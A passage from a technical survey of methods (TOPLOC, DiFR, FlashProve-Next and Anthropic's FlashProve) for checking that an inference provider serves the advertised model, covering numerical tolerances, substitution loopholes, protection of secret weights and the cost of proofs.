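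| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Integer | +1.9% | 88.7% | −1.6 | −1.4 |

The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B differs from the original at 13.7% of positions, three times as often as the 8-bit copy. At that rate, two replies to the same prompt would usually diverge within the first ten tokens. Task scores fall by less than two points, and different wording needn't mean a worse answer. Still, a customer who objects to silent 8-bit quantization would get a copy less faithful to the original than the 8-bit one, though it would be openly declared.

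Customers can also notice changes that the task scores don't show. On GSM8K, the original Qwen3-32B began by thinking aloud in 92 of 1,319 answers, and the integer version did so in 527. Solberg attributes most of that model's loss in score to this change of style. The longest answers in these tests had 1,024 tokens, so the tests don't show whether small differences build up over a long chain of reasoning.

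For Qwen2.5-32B, about a third of the extra perplexity comes from rounding the *queries* and *keys*, the numbers that attention compares, to 8 bits. Solberg estimates that using 12 bits would avoid this loss but lengthen the proof by 30% at 4,096 tokens and 68% at 16,384. The source of the other two thirds is still unclear. For the Qwen3 models, Solberg found that dividing the available precision differently between queries and keys removed 23% of the extra perplexity for the 32B model and 53% for the other, without adding proving time.

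## Numerical tolerance and substitutes close to the advertised model

A model converted to integer arithmetic gives the same result on every machine, but its answers differ somewhat from those of the original model, M. A provider that keeps its ordinary floating-point software serves M itself, but two honest runs can then give different results. Any check on such a service therefore has to allow small differences, and a substitute that is cheaper to run may differ from M by no more than the check allows.

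### Why two honest runs differ

Floating-point sums depend on the order of addition, which is why Sable needs an integer model. Graphics cards usually add at 32 bits, where changing the order makes only a tiny difference. But most models store the results in a 16-bit format called bf16, which keeps only about eight binary digits, so a tiny difference can change how a result rounds. Later layers can then enlarge the rounding difference.

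The order depends on the *kernel*, the small program that carries out an operation on the graphics card, and serving software chooses kernels partly based on how busy the server is. The type of card and how a provider splits a matrix across several cards also matter. In mixture-of-experts models, other customers' requests can change which experts process a token, because each expert has limited capacity.

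*DiFR* cites an experiment in which Qwen3-235B gave 80 different replies to the same prompt over 1,000 runs without random sampling. The differences inside the model are more modest. When Liu varied the number format, kernel and token position in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, the features of honest runs drifted by 2.1% at the median and 6.5% at the 95th percentile.

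Special kernels that always add in the same order remove this variation if both sides use the same kind of card and the same software. The verifier can then require identical numbers. But providers use many kinds of hardware, so most checks need a tolerance.

### What a tolerance trades

Let D be the deviation between what the provider sent and what the verifier recomputed, and suppose the verifier accepts a reply if D is at most τ. The tolerance τ sets both error rates:

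$$\alpha(\tau)=\Pr[D>\tau \mid M \text{ ran}],\qquad \beta(\tau)=\Pr[D\le\tau \mid M' \text{ ran}]$$

Let α be the rate of false alarms and β the rate of missed substitutions. Raising the threshold τ lowers α and raises β. Suppose honest runs of M produce deviations between 0 and 3, an unrelated model produces deviations above 50, and an 8-bit copy of M produces deviations between 2 and 5. Any τ from 3 to 50 separates M from the unrelated model without error, but no τ can do the same for the 8-bit copy, because its deviations overlap with honest ones between 2 and 3.

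Averaging over many tokens helps because the random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens, so a substitute half as far from M takes four times as many tokens to detect. The verifier also has to decide which hardware and software count as honest, and each addition can widen the range of numerical differences within which a substitute may go undetected.

### TOPLOC: comparing the largest values

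*TOPLOC* compares only the largest entries of the last layer's hidden states. Small entries often arise when two nearly equal numbers cancel, which leaves mostly rounding error. In 2,000 replies from Llama-3.1-8B, the *exponent*, the part of a floating-point number that sets its size, was the same in both runs for 99.5% of the 128 largest entries and 91.5% of all 4,096 entries.

The provider takes one hidden state for the prompt and one for every 32 tokens of the reply, and keeps the positions and values of the 128 largest entries in each. It stores them as a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, which takes 258 bytes. The verifier runs the prompt and reply through M in one prefill pass, finds the 128 largest entries itself, and evaluates the polynomial at those positions to get the provider's values. It rejects the reply if more than 38 exponents differ. Where the exponents agree,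 it compares the mantissas, which range from 0 to 127, and rejects the reply if the mean difference exceeds 10 or the median exceeds 8.

The honest tests covered Llama-3.1-8B, Intellect-1 and Gemma-2-9B on two types of graphics card, with three attention kernels. The substitution tests added Llama-3.1-70B.

| What the provider ran | Differing exponents out of 128 |
|---|---|
| M on other cards or with other kernels | at most 28 |
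| M with a hidden system prompt | at least 67 |
| Another model | at least 125 |

One fingerprint is therefore enough to detect a different model. The paper reports no errors of either kind, but its thresholds were chosen after the same error statistics were known.

Changes in numerical precision are harder to detect. The smallest change that *TOPLOC* reliably detects is from 32 to 16 bits, where a 32-bit verifier rejected every reply computed at 16 bits. In preliminary tests, the margin between 16 and 8 bits was small, and the paper suggests it may be usable only if both sides have the same hardware and attention kernel. *DiFR* criticises TOPLOC's single threshold for missing quantized copies. But in DiFR's own experiments, classifiers trained for each model on TOPLOC's errors recognised 4-bit copies from a few tokens, so the fingerprints contain more information than the published thresholds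 use.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a reasoning model on outside computers that the organisers did not trust. Their verifiers used TOPLOC to check the generated text up to 100 times faster than the computers had produced it. They could also check only random batches, rewarding valid work and penalising invalid work.

### DiFR: replaying the random draw

*DiFR* contains two methods. Token-DiFR needs no evidence beyond the reply, because it checks whether M would have drawn the same tokens from a known random seed. It uses the way most serving software samples. The software adds a random number $g_i$, multiplied by the temperature T, to the score $\ell_i$ of each possible token, and picks the token with the highest total:

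$$z_i = \ell_i + T\,g_i$$

Suppose three tokens have scores of 5.0, 4.6 and 2.0, the seed gives the random numbers 0.1, 0.6 and 1.2, and T is 1. The totals are 5.1, 5.2 and 3.2, so M picks the second token. If the provider returned the first token, the gap is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it returned the third, the gap is 2.0, which suggests a different computation. The verifier caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* also replays the draw, but counting mismatches alone would ignore the size of the gap.

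Honest providers and verifiers agree on more than 98% of tokens, but a slightly altered model often agrees with M on more than 95%, so most tokens don't help distinguish the two models. The second method, Activation-DiFR, therefore compares hidden states. The provider and verifier each multiply their hidden states by the same random matrix, which compresses thousands of numbers into as few as two while roughly preserving distances. The verifier then measures the distance between the results.

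The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million tokens for each configuration. The table shows roughly how many tokens each method needs to distinguish honest service from altered service almost perfectly, with false alarms limited to 1%.

| Change | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 300 | 2 to 4 |
| Stored attention values at 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 | 4 (Llama), up to 20 (Qwen3-30B-A3B) |
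| Wrong seed | 100 to 500 | cannot detect |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | a few thousand | cannot detect |

Storing attention values in 8 bits was the smallest precision change tested. Detection was harder for Qwen3-30B-A3B when honest outputs came from a mix of hardware. Detecting even 4-bit weights could then take a few thousand tokens, and Token-DiFR's standard score no longer reliably detected the change in sampling temperature.

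For the same model, an honest run that used Hugging Face instead of vLLM as the serving software deviated about as much as 8-bit storage did. The researchers left this run out of the honest group and say that users must decide whether to accept such a difference. If they had counted it as honest, the tolerance would have grown to about the size of the deviation caused by 8-bit storage, which they wanted to detect as cheating.

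Partial substitution is even harder to detect with Token-DiFR. If a 4-bit copy answers one request in ten, the average gap is a tenth of what it would be if the copy answered every request, so the verifier needs about a hundred times as many tokens, or 30,000. The verifier can avoid this increase by scoring each reply separately, as long as the replies have 300 tokens or more. Most replies are too short to detect an 8-bit copy this way.

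### Which parallel serving they catch

TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR catch a provider that runs M on the prompt and uses M′ to write the reply, because they also fingerprint the reply's tokens. Neither catches laundering, where M′ writes the reply and M then processes the finished text. *TOPLOC* states this limitation and leaves the checking of token choices to other methods. The verifiers for INTELLECT-2 ran a separate check on sampling.

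Token-DiFR detects laundering if the client sets the seed and M′ outputs enough tokens that M wouldn't have. No seed is needed at temperature zero, so users of open models can test providers today. But a dishonest provider could run M for temperature-zero requests and M′ for everything else.

TOPLOC and Token-DiFR both rerun M, so the verifier needs the weights and the full prompt. TOPLOC rejected every case with an added system prompt, even when the addition was only a few words long, so an honest provider with undisclosed instructions would also fail. Token-DiFR also needs the provider's sampling code, and its tests do not cover speculative sampling.

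Baser and colleagues describe attacks on fingerprints made from a model's largest final-layer values, as TOPLOC's are. The attacker alters the weights, the prompt or the intermediate values to change the answer's meaning, for example by swapping a name or reversing a negation, while the largest values barely change. This threatens the correctness of answers more than the customer's money, since the tampering provider still has to run M.

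A small model trained to imitate M's last hidden states is the more relevant attack for substitution. *TOPLOC* considers it unlikely, arguing that a model able to do this would perform as well as M. But the imitation needs to get only 90 of 128 exponents right and the other digits close, and the provider can compute it after the reply is finished, when it already knows every next word. Liu's low-compute imitations came within three times the threshold of a different fingerprint, so the attack is worth testing here.

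### FlashProve-Next: proving that the errors are only rounding

Song's FlashProve-Next removes the need for a verifier with the weights and still lets the provider use its normal floating-point software. The provider proves in zero knowledge that randomly chosen parts of the run contain no errors larger than rounding can explain:

1. The provider commits to M and to a *rounding contract*, which states the largest error that its hardware may make in each kind of operation.
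2. While M answers, the provider's software records the inputs and outputs of every matrix product and attention step.
3. The provider commits to these records, and a random challenge picks blocks of computation, in proportion to their cost, and tokens of the reply.
4. The proof recalculates each chosen block from its recorded inputs and shows that the recorded output lies within the contract's limit. It also shows that the sampling rule could have picked each chosen token, allowing for rounding.

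For a sum of products, the limit has the form

$$|\hat y - y| \le \gamma \sum_i |w_i x_i| + \eta$$

where ŷ is the provider's result, y the exact one, γ a small constant that depends on the number format and the order of addition, and η an allowance for numbers too small to store. Take γ = 0.00001 and ignore η. If the two products are 1,000 and −999, their sum is 1 and the limit is about 0.02, or 2% of the result. If they are 1,000 and 999, the limit is the same but amounts to only 0.001% of the result. A fixed percentage would either reject honest sums of the first kind or be far too generous with the second. Storing the result in bf16 adds another allowance of up to 0.4%.

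The limits stay small because each check starts from recorded inputs, so errors from earlier steps don't accumulate. Song also calculated rigorous limits for checking only at layer boundaries. For Qwen3-0.6B, these were typically about 10⁸⁸ times the change a layer makes, so a check that used them would accept anything.

This makes the checks very sensitive to quantization. When Song tested an 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B, every quantized matrix product exceeded its error limit, and the worst errors were typically 55 to 438 times the limit. These products account for 68% of the computation, which exceeds the default threshold of one half. The share was the same for a 4-bit copy. The test used six prompts with 48 generated tokens each and simulated the 8-bit arithmetic in software.

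If a provider skips every other layer and records zeros as inputs, its matrix products are still correct, because any matrix times zero is zero. This saved 38% of the computation, but the original accounting counted only 0.01% as wrong. Song now counts a block's computation as wrong if any step it depends on, up to three steps back, contains an error. The preprint gives the corrected share as 98.7% in one place and 38% in another. At 38%, the provider would still pass, because that is below the default threshold.

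### How often honest service would fail

Song checked 1,846,272 blocks of matrix computation from honest runs of five models with up to 30 billion parameters and found no false rejections. This is good evidence that the limits fit the tested hardware, but it doesn't establish the intended failure rate of less than one reply in a million. If the blocks are independent, the true rate could still be as high as 1.6 failures per million blocks. A full proof samples 210 blocks, so up to one honest reply in 3,000 could fail.

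Song therefore relies on a theorem that honest replies always stay within tolerance if every operation meets the contract. Whether real hardware meets it has to be tested. In PyTorch's default configuration, some kernels store partial sums at 16 bits, and 2,268 of 3,024 tested results on Qwen3-0.6B exceeded their limits, by up to 31 times. Switching to 32-bit sums and 32-bit token scores fixes this but reduces throughput by 1.2–2.7%.

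Song has produced complete proofs only for small models.

| Model | Samples | Total time | Proof size | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 315 | 3,878 s | 150 MB | 12.0 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B, newer version | 153 | 570 s | 8 MiB | 10.8 s |
| Qwen3-4B, newer version | 6 | 273 s | 8 MiB | 7.2 s |

The two versions ran on different graphics cards, so part of the speedup comes from hardware. The newer version still takes about 103 times as long as generating the reply. The Qwen3-4B proof uses two of its six samples to check tokens, so if half the tokens in a reply were replaced, it would miss the change one time in four. The 315-sample proof also traced dependencies only one step back instead of three.

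In a separate test on Qwen3-0.6B with 12 samples, the verifier accepted an honest proof and rejected 13 kinds of cheating, including a real 4-bit copy of the model and a truncated context. The results come from one researcher, and nobody has independently replicated them. The proof checker Lean has verified parts of the mathematics, but not that the program's equations correctly describe the model.

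### Just under half

The default thresholds of one half leave a much larger gap than rounding does. They apply separately to processing the prompt, generating the reply and choosing its tokens. A provider can therefore always pass while skipping just under half of the computation and replacing just under half of the tokens in every reply.

The separation does prevent a simpler substitution, in which M′ generates the entire reply. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, generation accounts for only about 5% of the computation, so M′ could do all of it without coming near a single common threshold.

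Song argues that mixing two models within a reply is impractical, because both must stay in memory and the saving can't exceed the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 30% roughly doubles the proving work, and to 20% roughly triples it.

Laundering with a close copy is harder to dismiss. If the copy agrees with M on 95% of tokens, as slightly altered models often do in the DiFR tests, the token threshold would have to be 5% or lower to reject the reply reliably. By Song's formula, that requires 1,419 token samples instead of 105. A 500-token reply has fewer tokens than that, so checking every token would be simpler.

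### Attention that nobody would miss

A provider can also save computation without exceeding any limit. For each new token, attention gives every earlier token a weight, and in a long text most of these weights are tiny. Leaving out the smallest weights changes the result by less than the rounding error the check must allow.

Song measured how much this could save on Qwen3-4B, using Newton's *Opticks* and source code from Python's standard library. The test dropped the tokens with the smallest weights for as long as the result stayed within half its limit.

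| Context | Attention's share of computation | Could be skipped, outputs recorded | Could be skipped, total weight also recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 25% | 12–15% | 6–8% |
| 16,384 tokens | 57% | 34–40% | 19–24% |
| 32,768 tokens | 73% | 52–55% | 33–37% |

The last column adds the logarithm of the total weight before scaling, which the attention kernel already produces. Dropping tokens lowers that total, so recording it makes the omission easier to detect. Song makes this the default and requires providers to publish the possible saving for each context length.

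Taking more samples or lowering the thresholds wouldn't help, because every block with skipped attention counts as correct. The figures are upper limits, though, because the test had all the true attention weights available in advance. A real provider would have to predict which tokens it could ignore without first doing the work it wants to avoid.

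## Very large models and secret weights

A scheme for verifying the most capable commercial models must handle large models, long texts and enormous traffic while keeping the weights secret. Nobody has yet demonstrated one that does all four. FlashProve, which the AI company Anthropic released on 2 November 2026, comes closest on size and secrecy, but it handles only short texts and needs far too much computation to cover every reply.

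### Size alone

Some of the evidence for other schemes comes from small models. Liu tested models with up to 9 billion parameters, and Song has produced complete proofs only for models with up to 4 billion. But Merbaum and colleagues ran their check of matrix products on a 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 model, and memory use peaked at 7.0 GB, so size is no longer a fundamental obstacle if the weights are public.

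The same scheme would quickly reveal secret weights. For every matrix W, the client knows the input x and receives the exact product Wx. Once it has seen as many linearly independent inputs as W has columns, it can solve for every entry of W. The widest matrix in Qwen3-32B has 25,600 columns, and each token supplies one input, so about fifty replies of 500 tokens would be enough. Merbaum and colleagues designed the scheme for public weights, and a company with a secret model can't use it.

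### How ordinary proofs give the weights away

Sable also reveals the weights, though more slowly, through the error-correcting code in its commitment. Suppose a model has only two weights, 3 and 5. The provider writes them as the line f(X) = 3 + 5X and commits to its values at X = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 8, 13, 18 and 23. One proof reveals the value 13 at X = 2, and a later proof reveals 23 at X = 4. A client who has seen both can find the line through these two points and recover the weights from its equation.

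In Sable, a column of $2^{23}$ weights becomes $2^{24}$ numbers in groups of four, and any half of the numbers determines the column. Each proof opens 153 random groups out of $2^{22}$. After T proofs, the client has seen a share of about

$$1 - e^{-153\,T/2^{22}}$$

which reaches one half at T ≈ 19,000. Solberg therefore warns that a provider who used Sable for a secret model would end up publishing it. *Seal, Then Sample*, whose authors proved samples from a 70B model, doesn't offer secrecy either. Lim and Yong make no zero-knowledge claim for their prototype and say that its proofs may reveal information about the weights.

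A *hiding commitment* mixes random numbers into the encoded weights. In the example, the provider could add a random third coefficient, say 7, and commit to values of 3 + 5X + 7X². A client who sees the value 41 at X = 2 learns nothing about the weights, because in arithmetic modulo a prime, any two weights give 41 with a suitable third coefficient. But if the provider opens the value 15 at X = 1 in a later proof, the client can eliminate the random number and learn that three times the first weight plus twice the second is 19. Each random number protects one opening, so a commitment with a fixed number of them starts to leak information about the weights once the openings outnumber them.

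The provider also needs to disguise the messages it sends during the proof. In the sumcheck example, it sent 7X + 2, whose coefficients are sums of values it may want to hide. To mask them, it first commits to a random function g, whose values add up to, say, 20. The verifier then picks a random multiplier, say 2, and they run the check on f + 2g, whose sum is 11 + 40 = 51. If the first message for g is 6X + 7, the provider sends (7X + 2) + 2(6X + 7) = 19X + 16. The verifier can still check that 16 + 35 = 51, but it can't separate f's part from the random part.

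Cryptographers have a strict test for whether such masking works. A proof is zero-knowledge if a program without the weights could write transcripts that nobody can tell from real ones. Unlike a real provider, the program may choose the verifier's challenges itself. If it succeeds, the transcripts can't contain information about the weights.

### How FlashProve works

Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, a company that develops cryptographic proof systems. The researchers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion process any one token. They started from a third party's 4-bit copy of the weights. The process has four steps:

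1. The provider converts M into an integer model, with tables for the non-linear operations.
2. It makes a hiding commitment to the weights. This takes about 39 minutes, and each client downloads the 6.5 MB result once.
3. For each request, it runs the integer model on a window of up to 1,024 tokens and proves in zero knowledge which token comes next.
4. The client checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply. It needs neither the weights nor a graphics card.

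According to Solberg, FlashProve encodes its data with Reed–Solomon codes and builds Merkle trees over the result, as Sable does. It calculates modulo a 64-bit prime instead of Sable's 31-bit one, which leaves more room for large sums.

Most of the published figures appear in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). On one H100 GPU and 24 CPU cores, the prover handles about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and the client checks it in about 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads, or 21 seconds on one. Anthropic made these measurements itself, but it has published the prover and the verifiers, so others can repeat them.

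The speed depends on proving 24 requests together. At 110 tokens per second, such a batch takes about 223 seconds, or 9.3 seconds per request. Merbaum and colleagues cite 58.8 seconds for proving one next token after a 1,024-token prompt. If both figures describe the same version of the program, the whole batch shares roughly 52 seconds of work, and each request adds about 7 seconds. Proving a request immediately therefore takes much more work than waiting to prove it in a full batch.

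The prover fits on one 80 GB card because it keeps the weights in the computer's main memory and sends them to the card one part at a time. It needs about 260 GB of main memory according to Solberg, or 290 GB according to Help Net Security.

FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as serving the model across Anthropic's runs, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Song gives nearly the same range, 71 to 93. The serving baseline is vLLM running an 8-bit version of the model on eight H100s, and the comparison covers only prompt processing. Decoding takes more time per token, so the multiple would be smaller for requests with long replies.

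### Two verifiers

Anthropic supplies a fast verifier in C++ for everyday use and a slow one in Lean, the proof checker that Song also uses. The researchers used Lean to prove that the protocol accepts honest proofs, rejects false claims except with negligible probability, and hides the weights. They also proved that the theorem on false claims covers every claim the Lean verifier accepts. The C++ verifier has no such guarantee, but the two verifiers agreed on every test proof.

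Help Net Security points out that the system exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code. The team does not promise that all three match. A person still has to read the definitions in Lean and judge whether they describe the intended protocol, because Lean checks only that the conclusions follow from them.

No formal proof covers the prover program, and this gap matters more for secrecy than any fault in the verifier. A faulty prover can't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak the weights while every proof still passed, because it draws the random numbers that hide them. A company would want an independent audit of the prover code before using it with a secret model.

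### What a proof covers

By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token. Suppose the window contains a 500-token prompt and the first 499 tokens of the reply. The proof shows that the integer model would choose the 500th token of the reply, but it doesn't check the first 499, so M′ could have written them.

An auditor can still catch a cheat by choosing the position at random after the reply arrives. If M′ picks the same token as the integer model at 80% of positions, each proof has a 20% chance of exposing it, and 14 audits catch it with 95% probability. This assumes that an honest provider serves the integer model itself and so never fails an audit. According to Solberg, Anthropic found that the integer model's top choice differed from the original 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. If an honest provider served the 16-bit model and failed 9.4% of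 the audits, telling it from the cheat would take about 115 audits instead of 14.

A whole reply is much less likely to match than a single token. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the integer model's top choices at every position. This is unsurprising, because even if only 6.8% of positions differed, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in a thousand times. The researchers scored these replies without running the full cryptographic check, and the mismatches are not evidence of substitution.

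FlashProve therefore has an optional policy that checks every token of a stored reply against a looser rule, which also accepts tokens other than the integer model's top choice. Ticong reports that checking every token did not measurably affect speed.

The looser rule lets honest floating-point replies pass more often, but it weakens the guarantee because it also gives a substitute more acceptable tokens at every position. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling either, so a provider could pass off a reply from a close relative of M as M's if every token satisfies the rule. How often this would work depends on the exact rule and the pair of models. Testing real substitutes would be more informative than the 192 honest replies.

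Unlike Sable, FlashProve doesn't check whether the reply stopped in the right place, so a truncated reply still passes. It also works only with mixture-of-experts models. Anthropic calls the code an unmaintained research artifact, and according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, there are no current plans to deploy it at Anthropic or other laboratories.

### VerInf and Attestable

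According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic's report compares FlashProve with two other systems. One of them, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model, or about 51 seconds per token, which makes FlashProve more than 5,000 times faster. FlashProve's developers made this comparison themselves, and hardware differences may explain part of the gap in speed.

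The start-up Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens per second for a different model, but these figures are self-reported and it hasn't published its code. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists the model as Gemma 4 31B and gives 53 tokens per second as the result for single requests on one H100, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and wrote that it had solved a problem others considered impossible. In the same announcement, it called the measurements alpha results and described the 16,000-token window and the use of integers in matrix products as temporary limitations.

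If Gemma 4 31B uses all its parameters for every token, Attestable's lower figure amounts to 31 × 53 ≈ 1,640 billion parameters per second. FlashProve reaches 17 × 110 = 1,870 billion in batches of 24, but only about 300 billion if a single request takes 58.8 seconds. Attestable's claim would be a large advance for single requests, and its window is 16 times as long. But outsiders can't tell whether its proofs establish as much as FlashProve's until they can run the system and examine the proofs.

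### Leaks outside the proof

FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture, so a client learns how many layers the model has and how wide they are. Many companies keep these details secret too. Song wants to hide them, along with system prompts and hidden reasoning, but leaves hiding the differences between architectures to future work. The newer, faster version of Song's program also lacks a finished argument that it is zero-knowledge.

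Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes could reveal something about the weights, a risk the current version does not address. If proving takes longer when a text uses many different experts, a client could send chosen prompts, time the proofs and gradually learn how the weights assign tokens to experts. A provider could prevent this by delivering every proof after a fixed delay. The delay would have to be at least as long as the slowest proof takes, and heavy traffic must not change it in a way that depends on the secrets.

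Whether a proof arrives can also reveal information. Suppose a provider answers with ordinary floating-point software but can prove only what the integer model would have produced. When the two models' outputs differ, which depends on hidden values inside the model, the provider has no proof to send. Song argues that if such failures happen at any rate above zero, a client can eventually use them to tell two possible secrets apart. For example, a client might suspect that the provider uses one of two system prompts, and find a question for which the proof fails 1% of the time with one prompt and never with the other. Repeating the question about 300 times would reveal which prompt is in use with 95% probability.

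This objection is weaker when the provider serves the integer model itself, because every reply then has a proof unless an intermediate value exceeds its limit. That never happened in Solberg's tests, though someone who knew the weights could search for such a case. Song avoids the mismatch by proving the floating-point run itself, and adds a public log of outages so that failures for other reasons aren't mistaken for secrets.

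### Renewing a commitment nobody can read

FlashProve's commitment lasts for at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. The provider then has to make a new commitment with fresh random numbers, which looks unrelated to the old one. The provider could switch to other weights at that point, so customers need evidence that both commitments contain the same model. Song avoids renewal by opening the committed weights inside the zero-knowledge proof, where the verifier never sees them.

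A commitment to secret weights is most useful when someone has tested the model behind it. An evaluator can demand proofs during a safety test, and customers can later check that their replies come from the same committed weights. These checks would expose a laboratory that used a more expensive model for benchmarks than for its customers, a form of cheating that UA.News mentions. Anthropic also suggests that regulators could use such proofs to require companies to serve only approved models.

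The provider can also prove how well the committed model performs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists zkLLMPoT, a system that proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, proving the operations zkLLMPoT covers took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. A good score rules out a substitute that is clearly worse, but it doesn't identify the model.

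### Scaling the figures up

The estimates below are arithmetic, and nobody has measured them. FlashProve handles 110 tokens per second for a model with about 17 billion active parameters. If the work grows in proportion to active parameters, a model with 49 billion, such as Mistral Large 4, would reach

$$110 \times \frac{17}{49} \approx 38$$

tokens per second on the same card. A 1,024-token request would take 27 seconds instead of 9.

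The assumption is optimistic if the total number of parameters also matters, and Solberg's measurements suggest it does. Sable's proofs took nearly as long for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion parameters per token, as for a model that uses all of its 32 billion. A text of that length probably sends tokens to most of the experts, so the prover has to process most of the weights. FlashProve handles this far better, running 6 to 11 times faster per active parameter and token than Sable did for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but its researchers tested only one model.

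A busy service could not realistically prove every reply. With a billion 1,024-token requests a day, it would need about 310,000 H100s, each proving 38 tokens per second. It would also use up a FlashProve commitment every 24 minutes, while making a new one takes 39 minutes for the smaller model. If auditors demand proofs for one request in 1,000, the service needs only about 310 H100s, each commitment lasts 16 days, and the proofs take up some 19 TB a day at their present size. As with Sable, random audits keep the work affordable for a company of that scale.

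Long contexts are harder to avoid. The work for attention grows with the square of the text's length. Sable took 145 seconds longer for one text of 16,384 tokens than for four of 4,096, and the difference comes from attention between distant parts of the longer text. From these timings, attention accounts for about 193 of the longer text's 398 seconds. At 131,072 tokens, eight times the length, attention would take 64 times as long and everything else eight times as long:

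$$64 \times 193 + 8 \times 205 \approx 14{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or nearly four hours. The work per token would be about eight times what it is at 1,024 tokens. If attention added as much to the hypothetical 49B proof, the rate would fall from 38 tokens per second to about 5, and one such request would take a single H100 almost eight hours. It would also need a different way of managing memory, since Sable's 16,384-token proof already fills 72 of its card's 96 GiB.

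Some recent models restrict most of their layers to a window of nearby tokens, which Solberg expects to remove most of the extra work. Faster provers will also help. The workshop summary *AViD Workshop 2026* calls real-time proofs for the largest models increasingly plausible in the coming years. If zkLLM's proof for a 13B model covered 2,048 tokens, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* also assumes, FlashProve is already about 56 times faster than zkLLM per active parameter and token, partly because it runs on a newer card.

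Until provers can handle long texts, a provider can cheat on them. If nobody can demand a proof for more than 1,024 tokens, a provider can run M on every request within that limit and M′ on all the longer ones. It would pass every audit and save the most on the requests that take the most computation.
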